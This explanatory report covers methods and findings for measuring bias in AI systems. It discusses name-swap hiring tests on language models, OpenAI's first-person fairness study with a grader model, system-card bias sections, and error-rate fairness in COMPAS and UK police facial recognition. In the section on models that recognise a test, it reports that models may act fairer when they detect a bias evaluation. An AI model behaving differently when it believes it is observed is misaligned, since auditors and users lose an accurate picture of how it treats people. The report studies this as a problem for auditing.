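The clearest result on age comes from Bone and colleagues, who tested ten open models on vacancies in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. They changed a candidate's graduation year to imply an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. All ten models chose the older candidate less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, although they tended to favour Black and female candidates. In eight of the ten, the penalty for age was larger than in the "base" version of the same model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers may have worked harder to remove bias by race and gender than by age.

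Models' stated opinions on age can differ from their choices. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models judged statements such as "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and nine leaned towards older workers. An employer that asks a model for its views on age could therefore conclude the opposite of what a test of its choices would show.

Age is also unusually difficult to change on its own. If a tester changes only the graduation year, an older candidate may appear to have achieved less in a longer career. Adding jobs to fill the extra years changes the candidate's experience and seniority as well. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tried this with jobs from up to twenty years earlier and dropped the test for that reason. The results from Bone and colleagues are a good reason to investigate a model for age bias, but some of the penalty might be for an apparently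 slow career.

### Whether the cue means what the tester intends

A similar objection applies to names, which can signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names in their study. Bone and colleagues reply that they used 500 names for each combination of race and sex, so any other association would have to be shared across a very varied list. This rules out the quirks of individual names, but class could plausibly be associated with distinctively Black names in general. A stronger reply is that applicants with these names bear the effect whatever its explanation, though the explanation still matters to anyone trying to fix the model.

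Models may also fail to pick up the cue. Keita and colleagues gave each CV a name and other hints of ethnicity, such as membership of an association, and asked four models to identify the candidate's group. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A test meant to compare Black and White candidates might therefore be comparing a clear racial cue with none. Testers can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what it infers from the cue.

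Changing only the name can also miss the effect of describing men and women differently. In their main experiment, Keita and colleagues also gave male versions words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic". A smaller experiment, with 300 CVs and four models, tested the two kinds of cue separately. The male-coded wording raised salary estimates in every model. A male name, title and pronouns raised them in three of the four models when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described it as a senior expert trained in fairness. Some of the wording could be relevant to pay, though, since "technical lead" and "people manager" may suggest different jobs.

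### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it for bias. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests were identical apart from the names, most models nearly always divided the money equally. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the people in each prompt different stories, balanced so that no group had more deserving stories overall. The average gap by race rose from $36 to $121. The direction of bias also depended on the format, with models rating Asian claimants slightly above White ones when judging them one at a time but slightly below when ranking them side by side.

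Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five newer models and 40,726 requests, but could not. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. The estimated advantage of being listed first was at least as large as the estimated effect of any demographic cue, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was larger.

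The newer models usually recognised an undisguised test. When asked afterwards what the request was for, with no suggested answers, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised version. They always tied applications that differed only in the name. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not good evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. A fair model should also give the same rank to applications that are identical apart from the name.

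A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their analysis by adding artificial disparities of known size to their data. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk had reported for aid requests, but they could not rule one out in lending or triage. Their prompts were also minimal and left out the company details that brought bias back in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks. The newer models may therefore have shown no difference because they had improved or only because the test was easier.

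Employers can reduce this uncertainty by running the test on their own CVs, job advertisements and instructions, and chatbot operators can replay real conversations under other names. This makes the test resemble ordinary use. Employers can also disguise the test by mixing the altered applications with others of varying quality. The test needs repeating whenever the model or the prompt changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that writing dozens of matched CVs for every type of job is too slow for companies that update their models often, and proposes generating them automatically as part of the release process.

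### Equal treatment with unequal outcomes

A system can pass a perfectly designed name test and still select groups at very different rates. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed such a test, because it rejected applicants without a diploma regardless of the name on the form.

Testers can also change proxies. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some of the models then favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes a more systematic design, with 31 versions of each of 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney. Only the additional information section changes, giving explicit, community-related or subtle cues to ethnic background. Every version lists the same language, because earlier research had found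 that languages were the main way anonymous CVs reveal ethnicity.

A proxy may also be a qualification, which makes its effect harder to judge. Most people agree that a name should not affect a hiring decision, so any systematic effect of a name is a problem. But a model that responds to a college, a career break or a diploma might be using relevant information, and the counterfactual test can't determine whether it is. Supporters of equal treatment can fairly reply that the test was meant only to detect the influence of the cue, and that selection rates are meant to reveal other disparities. If an employer finds a large gap in selection rates but almost no effect of names, it should check which other inputs differ between the groups and whether the job requires them.

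## Comparing open-ended answers

A chatbot that helps a woman write her CV doesn't select or reject her, so there is no selection rate to compare. The same is true of most advice, stories and explanations. Comparing the average length of answers to men and women could mislead, since men might get longer answers only because they ask more questions about code. Supporters of equal treatment avoid this problem as they do in hiring, by keeping the request the same and changing only the name. They then have to decide which features of the two answers to compare.

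### Replaying real messages under other names

The founding study is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned fairness towards people judged by a system, such as job applicants. The researchers argue that chatbots need a separate test because people may use them more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

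A name can affect an ordinary conversation because some chatbots store it. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Its Memory feature saved details from earlier conversations, and the most common entry was the user's name. Users could also write a profile of themselves in Custom Instructions.

The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from real English-language conversations and removed personal information. They generated new answers to these messages while varying the name stored for the user, using names typical of men or women, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. They replayed only the first message because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants, along with a random sample of all chats.

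Nobody could read that many answers, and the conversations were private, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, as a grader. It made three kinds of comparison:

- It rated the quality of answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone.
- It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and did the same for pairs of racial groups.
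- It looked for recurring differences in style or content. The grader read seven messages at a time, each with an answer for both groups, and suggested differences such as "uses simpler language". It then checked for each difference across thousands of pairs, and the researchers kept those that were statistically significant after correcting for the number tested.

### Why reverse stereotypes are subtracted

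One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot suggests education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, the pair looks like a harmful stereotype. But a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so it could produce the same pair by chance. In this example, the numbers in the last column are invented:

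| | Name has no effect | Name has an effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women's names that get the education answer | 50% | 60% |
| Men's names that get the education answer | 50% | 40% |
| Stereotyped pairs (education for her, engineering for him) | 25% | 36% |
| Reverse pairs (engineering for her, education for him) | 25% | 16% |
| Net stereotype rate | 0 | 20 points |

When the name has no effect, a quarter of the pairs still look stereotyped, but just as many look like the reverse. Subtracting the reverse pairs removes the effect of chance. If w and m are the shares of women's and men's names that get the education answer, then:

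net rate = w(1 − m) − m(1 − w) = w − m

When there are only two possible answers, the net rate equals the gap between two selection rates on identical requests. The advantage of judging pairs is that nobody has to list the possible answers in advance.

In the real data, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so chance explained little of what the grader found. The subtraction could in principle hide a bias that favours women on some requests and men on others. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found requests where the models' answers went against stereotype, but a monitor should still examine each task separately.

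### What the study found

The researchers found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers from GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model. Across a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for every model. At a rate of 0.1%, a million conversations in which the chatbot knew the user's name would include about 1,000 affected answers.

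Rates also varied by task, which the overall figure doesn't show. Gender stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

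Differences in style were small. The grader judged the answer for the woman's name to use simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it judged the answer for the woman's name more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of pairs.

To check that the test can detect bias, the researchers also ran it on versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in these earlier versions. The test can therefore distinguish more biased models from less biased ones, at least for gender.

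The study did not test age, languages other than English, or anything about users beyond their names. Replaying the same message under another name also can't show how a chatbot responds to the differences in what groups write about and how they write. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), who found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less proficient in English. A chatbot could pass the name test and still give worse answers to people whose messages contain grammatical mistakes.

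### A grading model as a measuring instrument

When the researchers told the grader which group had received which answer, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, contradicting its first judgment. They reduced the problem by hiding this information and asking the grader which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

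They then checked the grader against people recruited online, starting with 50 pairs of answers for gender. The table gives the correlation between the grader's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. It also includes Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model the researchers tried as an alternative grader.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o as grader | Llama 3.1 405B as grader |
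|---|---:|---:|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The gender results are fairly trustworthy by this standard, although human raters have biases of their own. The low rates of racial stereotyping are weaker evidence, especially for Hispanic users, because the grader often disagreed with people about what counted as a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better. This holds for most of their comparisons, but for Hispanic and White names Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice as high. Some of that difference could be chance, because there were so few pairs, but an operator should still choose its grader separately for each comparison.

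Errors that are equally likely in both directions cancel out in the net rate, but missed stereotypes shrink it. If a grader overlooks half of the stereotyped pairs and half of the reverse ones, the reported net rate will be half the true one.

The style differences are the least certain results. In one pair of answers to a grammar question, the grader was completely confident that the first used simpler language, while 55% of people chose the second. Its judgements of simplicity correlated with people's at only 0.48. A split of 52.1% to 47.9% can therefore be statistically significant even if no user would notice it.

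### Tests since 2024

Later researchers have tried other ways to separate the effect of a user's identity from chance. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes collecting two sets of answers for one group and a third set for another, then measuring how similar the texts are. If two sets of answers to women differ from each other as much as they differ from a set of answers to men, gender probably isn't responsible. This method can detect differences that no grader would recognise as a stereotype, but someone still has to decide whether those differences matter.

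*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models were equally willing to answer users of different identities, but the tone of their answers differed systematically on measures such as sentiment, politeness and hedging. These differences varied by model. A user who gets the same salary advice in more hesitant language may be less likely to act on it. Eloundou and colleagues found no gap in quality even though tone was one of their criteria. The two studies used different models, and counting hedging words may also reveal small differences that an overall quality rating misses.

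*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by telling them to pretend to be a person of a particular age, race and gender. Each model responded to 600 news headlines by choosing an emotional reaction, such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy". In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models chose more negative reactions when playing Black characters than when playing White ones. This difference remained when the models were told whether a headline was true, and it also appeared for headlines unrelated to race. The effects of age varied between models.

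These results matter directly to companies whose chatbots play characters. They also show that racial associations persist in recent models. But the models were playing a Black person rather than answering one, so the study does not establish that Black users get gloomier answers.

### Bias tests in system cards

Developers publish some bias results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both have a section on first-person fairness. In the GPT-5.6 version, a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the differences between the answers. OpenAI says it chose the test's more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o mini showed high rates of bias on them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate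 users would encounter.

The test covers gender but not race or age. Using the same grader for each new model makes the scores easier to compare, but the published check against human ratings used answers from models released in 2024 or earlier. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern, because a newer model may handle the requests that caused trouble for GPT-4o mini but show bias on others. Dividing its score by ten would then underestimate its bias in ordinary use.

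The fairness section also sets no score at which OpenAI would retrain the model or delay its release. Without such a threshold, outsiders can use a bias score to compare models, but it doesn't commit anyone to act. The same card does set thresholds for tests of biological risk. The threshold on one test of virology knowledge is 31%, roughly the score of a strong human expert. The GPT-5.6 models exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, and OpenAI responded by classifying them as "High" capability, which requires extra safeguards.

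OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no first-person fairness result in its sections on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may still run the test internally, since Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their work had led to new internal evaluations.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for different things. The bias and integrity section of one of its system cards covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark's questions explicitly mention people's demographic groups. One describes an Asian man caught with heroin and a Black man who was there as his drug counsellor, then asks who uses drugs. This tests whether stereotypes distort a model's answers about other people, so a model could do well on it and still give Ashley and Brian different career advice. Anthropic also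 included bias in its standard safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Results across all these tests were mixed compared with the previous model, but the decline described in Anthropic's summary concerned harmful requests.

An operator could go further than these cards by repeating the replay method every month on new conversations, with a threshold for each task.

### Personalisation or stereotype

Users sometimes want answers tailored to them. Eloundou and colleagues present arguments for and against doing this. A chatbot that takes account of likely preferences could be more useful on average, but a name is not a reliable guide to a user's gender or race, let alone to what they want.

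Suppose equal numbers of women and men ask a chatbot about ECE, and 70% of the women mean early childhood education while 70% of the men mean electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot guesses from the user's name, it will be right for 70% of users, compared with 50% if it always assumes engineering. But the 30% of women who mean engineering will get the wrong answer, while the 70% of men who mean it will get the right one. In this case the chatbot can avoid the trade-off by covering both meanings or asking which one the user intended.

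The real ECE result is also hard to defend as a service to the user, because the difference between the two names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request. That change should not have mattered if the chatbot had a good reason to use the name.

OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content and age-restricted goods when it knows or predicts that a user of GPT-6 Astra is under 18. This treats people differently because of their age, and some adults will face restrictions meant for teenagers when the prediction is wrong. It is still easier to justify than giving women simpler explanations, because age is directly relevant to the limits and OpenAI has published the policy.

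It is therefore better to test whether a difference between answers is relevant to the request than whether the answers differ at all. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) describes an experiment that shows how an operator might do this. The researchers sent a model typical library questions, such as how a university's sports teams got their name, and varied the sender's name and role. A librarian might reasonably explain something differently to an undergraduate than to a professor, but not because one is named Ashley and the other Brian. If the model's answers to such questions vary systematically with the name, the library can treat that as a fault.

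Other cases are less clear. A girl might enjoy a story about a heroine, and a user with an Asian-sounding name might or might not want an Asian restaurant. It matters whether the user supplied the information to get a personalised answer. Someone who writes "I'd like somewhere that serves the food I grew up with" has done so, but a surname alone is not a request for personalisation.

Operators can build this distinction into their instructions. For ChatGPT's Custom Instructions feature, OpenAI told the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and to mention it only when directly related. Rates of gender stereotyping were about twice as high when the name came from Memory instead of Custom Instructions. The instruction might explain some of that difference, but Eloundou and colleagues did not test this.

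It is harder to control what a model infers without saying so. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which a user stated their race at the start and then discussed neutral subjects. The researchers measured how often OLMo, an open model, identified the user's race correctly:

| Method | Just after the introduction | At the end of the conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asking the model directly | 27.9% | 0.7% |
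| Asking indirect questions | 77.9% | 38.2% |
| Reading the model's internal activity | 100.0% | 74.5% |

By the end, the model almost never named the user's race when asked, but its answers to indirect questions still often reflected that race. An operator who asks a model whether it has detected a user's race could therefore be falsely reassured.

Raman and colleagues recommend that companies deploying these systems test them for fairness and disclose how they personalise answers. Disclosure would help most when the chatbot has inferred something wrong about the user, because the user could then correct it. ChatGPT users can already delete a stored name or turn Memory off, but neither stops a model from inferring things about them from how they write.

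## Equal accuracy: comparing error rates

Unlike most advice and stories, many AI outputs have one right answer. For example, a system may judge whether an applicant can do a job or whether a face on CCTV belongs to a suspect. On the equal accuracy view, a monitor should check whether such a system is wrong equally often for each group and whether its scores mean the same thing for each.

The main argument for comparing error rates is that everyone deserves the same chance of a correct decision, which equal selection rates don't guarantee. Comparing error rates would expose an employer that equalised selection rates by recommending unqualified women. It also allows selection rates to differ when groups really do differ in qualifications.

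Comparing error rates can also reveal faults that a counterfactual test would miss. A face-matching system has no name to swap, and it may work less well on some groups' faces. Detecting this requires checking its answers against the correct ones.

### Error rates in the screening example

The true positive rate is the share who receive the favourable output among people who merit it, and the false positive rate is the share who receive it among people who don't. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share who merit the output among people who receive it.

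| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True positive rate | Qualified applicants recommended ÷ all qualified applicants | 450 ÷ 600 = 75% | 135 ÷ 180 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified applicants recommended ÷ all unqualified applicants | 50 ÷ 400 = 12.5% | 17 ÷ 220 = 7.7% |
| Precision | Qualified applicants recommended ÷ all applicants recommended | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 135 ÷ 152 = 89% |

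The model fails the four-fifths rule, but it gives qualified men and qualified women the same chance of an interview, and its recommendations are about equally reliable for both sexes. It fails a test that requires equal false positive rates, because an unqualified man is about 1.6 times as likely as an unqualified woman to get an interview. The z-statistic for this gap is 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain it. Comparing error rates takes more data than comparing selection rates because each error rate uses only part of a group, in this case 220 of the 400 women.

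Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if the people who receive it have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group. If 80% of men who score 0.8 turn out to be qualified, so should 80% of women who score 0.8. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A tool can be calibrated for one characteristic but not another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites early research that found a US federal risk tool to be calibrated by race but not by gender.

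Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 60% of the men and 45% of the women are qualified, and the screening model gives every man a score of 0.60 and every woman 0.45. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the employer would interview every man and no women.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool developed by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the two years after scoring. The "positive" output is a high-risk label, so a false positive can deprive someone of their liberty.

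ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it labeled Black defendants low-risk at about half the rate of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the right measure was precision. Black and white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Academic critics argued for calibration instead and showed that COMPAS satisfied it.

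Chouldechova's reanalysis of ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants supported both sides' figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its precision was similar for both groups when the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or more. But its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off, including the cut-off of 7 that some critics preferred. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

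### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, the share who truly belong in the positive category. For COMPAS, p is the share who reoffend. The numbers of true and false positives are:

true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision is the share of all positives that are true, so the ratio of false to true positives must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives:

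FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the screening example, the base rate is the share of applicants who are qualified, 60% for men and 45% for women:

men: 0.60/0.40 × 0.10/0.90 × 0.75 = 12.5%

women: 0.45/0.55 × 0.112/0.888 × 0.75 = 7.7%

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the middle term is the same for both but the first term differs. Their true positive rates and false positive rates therefore can't both be equal unless the system produces no false positives.

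The employer could close either remaining gap by changing how many unqualified women the model recommends, but closing one would widen the other, and neither change would get another qualified woman an interview. Recommending two fewer unqualified women would raise precision for women to 90%, the same as for men, but lower their false positive rate to 6.8%, further below the men's 12.5%. Matching the men's false positive rate would require recommending ten or eleven more unqualified women, which would lower precision for women to about 83%.

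In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, mainly because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders high-risk. If COMPAS had made errors at the same rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, a high-risk label would have been right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and the tool would have failed Northpointe's test.

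Chouldechova considers keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, but the tool would then miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference in precision allows a much wider range of error rates. But with separate cut-offs, two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race, which supporters of equal treatment would reject.

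### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who belong in the positive category have the same average score in each group.
- People who don't belong in it also have the same average score in each group.

A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of those cases. Meeting them doesn't make a system useful, since a tool that gives everyone the same score can do so when base rates are equal.

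The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so a court would face the same conflict if it replaced COMPAS with a judge's own estimates of risk. The proof doesn't establish that a particular gap in error rates is acceptable. Some difference in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable given its equal precision, but equal precision did not have to be the priority.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others. A sensible way to choose is to consider whom each error harms. When the output is a penalty, false positives matter most because they penalize people who did nothing to warrant it. When the output is an opportunity, such as an interview, the true positive rate matters more because it shows how often the system passes over people who merit one. Calibration is essential when a person uses the score to make a decision.

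### Facial searches by UK police

Sometimes an accuracy gap is unrelated to base rates. UK police compare photographs of unknown people, often from CCTV or phones, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it had commissioned. The software returns photographs whose similarity to the search image exceeds a threshold, and officers then examine them.

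The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm then in use. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false. It held roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

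| Match threshold | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, white | True matches, Asian | True matches, Black | True matches, white |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

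At a threshold of 0.80, true match rates were nearly equal, but false matches were far more common for Asian and Black volunteers than for white ones. A monitor that checked only true match rates would have missed this disparity. The exact ratio is very uncertain because white volunteers had so few false matches, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. The rate for Black volunteers also differed greatly by sex, with false matches in 9.9% of searches for women and 0.4% for men. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

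These gaps arose because the algorithm was worse at telling some people's faces apart. The impossibility results can't explain them, since the laboratory ran both kinds of search for volunteers in every group and the base rates were therefore similar by design.

A false match affects the person in the database whose photograph the software returns, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search image. A group that police search for more often would therefore have more false matches even if error rates were equal. At a threshold of 0.70, with searches divided evenly among the groups, white men made up 4% of the top false matches and Black women 37%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to reflect arrest figures, white men made up 29% and Black women 9%.

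Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test, but it introduced a gap in true match rates, which fell most for Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to the person in the photograph, though it may leave a crime unsolved. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, with few false matches and a true match rate of at least 96.8% for each ethnic group.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. According to its documents, the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

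This drop is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the test reduced the overall true match rate only from 99.0% to 91.9%. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, but a blurred CCTV image may get a low similarity score even when the match is correct. Many of the lost matches may also have been false. The published figures don't include how many of the lost leads were correct, so we can't judge what the police lost by using the higher threshold.

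The Home Office and the Council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. However, the Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's table of overall results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and exceeded that only at lower thresholds, where the ethnic gaps were large. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data use, also had little chance to intervene. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

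Better software can avoid much of this trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same test on the planned replacement. Every true match scored at least 3,981 on its scale, and no false match scored above 3,051. The algorithm therefore made no errors for any group at thresholds between those scores, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for perfect prediction. At a much higher threshold, it found 95% of true matches overall, but the rate again differed by group, at 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for white and 92.5% for Black volunteers.

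The perfect result may not hold in ordinary use, because the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and police images are often lower quality than the test images. Still, the result makes the older algorithm's gaps harder to excuse. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that later versions of its product had also greatly reduced bias.

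As of November 2026, inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

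### Accuracy gaps in multimodal models

General-purpose models that process video and sound can also be less accurate for some groups, and the size of the gap depends on the task. *SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 231 videos of real situations, such as job interviews and court proceedings. The models summarised the videos, answered multiple-choice questions about them and identified when particular events began and ended.

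Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was fairly stable across groups. The largest gap appeared when the best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, had to locate events in time. It succeeded on 40.9% of questions about videos showing Indigenous people and 19.5% of questions about videos showing Black people. An operator that tested only multiple-choice answers would have missed this difference.

The result does not show that the model responded to anyone's race. The groups appeared in different videos, and some videos may have been harder to follow. The racial labels were also judgements based on appearance, which a model drafted and people checked. With only 231 videos, a group's figure can depend on just a few. A stronger test would use videos matched for length, sound quality and topic, or videos of people from each group performing the same script.

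### When the true outcome is unknown

The most serious practical objection to error rates is that organisations often don't know the right answers, especially for people they rejected. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police rarely learn whether a person they failed to identify was in the database.

This affects some measures more than others. If the employer in the screening example interviews everyone the model recommends and can judge who is qualified, it can calculate precision. But it can't calculate the true or false positive rate, because both depend on how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. If 270 of the 400 women were qualified instead of 180, and the model recommended the same 152, its true positive rate for women would be 50% instead of 75%, well below the rate for men. Precision would still be 89%, and the employer couldn't detect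 the difference from its records.

Outcomes can also arrive late. ProPublica needed two years of records for each defendant, and a model may change several times in that period. Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well. Chouldechova notes that, in the figures available at the time, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no recorded reoffense may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the records will distort both the base rates and the error rates.

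When outcomes are missing, an organisation can test the system on cases with known answers, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers. This works well for identifying faces, where the right answer is who the photograph shows, but it is much harder for hiring or lending, where the answer depends on what someone would have done if given the job or loan.

In those cases, the organisation can give a random sample of rejected people that chance. The screening model rejected 248 women, of whom 45 were qualified. If the employer interviewed 100 of the 248 at random, it should find about 18 qualified women. Scaling this up gives an estimate of about 45 qualified women among all those rejected, and a true positive rate of about 75%. Sampling error would leave a range of roughly 70% to 82%, which is narrow enough to distinguish 75% from 50% but too wide to detect a small gap between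 men and women.

The employer would have to conduct 100 interviews for the sample, although it might hire some of the women it found. A lender would have to make some loans it expected to lose money on. Courts could not reasonably release high-risk defendants at random to test a score, so they will have to rely on assumptions about which of the defendants held in custody would have reoffended.

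## The case against acting on group disparities

Supporters of equal outcomes and of equal accuracy both think a large gap between groups calls for an explanation and perhaps a correction. People who hold the fourth view think the gap alone justifies neither. They want employers and lenders to judge applicants as individuals, and they object to changing any decision because of a group's totals. They would act on proof that a model marks down women's CVs, but they do not think unequal totals prove this.

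The economist Thomas Sowell makes the best-known case against acting on group disparities in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018). He argues that success usually requires several things at once, so small differences in each can multiply into a large difference in the result. Suppose a job has five requirements, and that 80% of men and 75% of women meet each one, independently of the others. About 33% of the men and 24% of the women will meet all five. That gives an impact ratio of 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold, although the ratio for each requirement alone is 0.94.

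Sowell also points to gaps within families. Among finalists for a US scholarship who came from five-child families, first-borns outnumbered all the later-born children combined. Sowell argues that if children of the same parents have such unequal results, nobody should expect equal results from groups that differ in age, schooling, location and choice of work.

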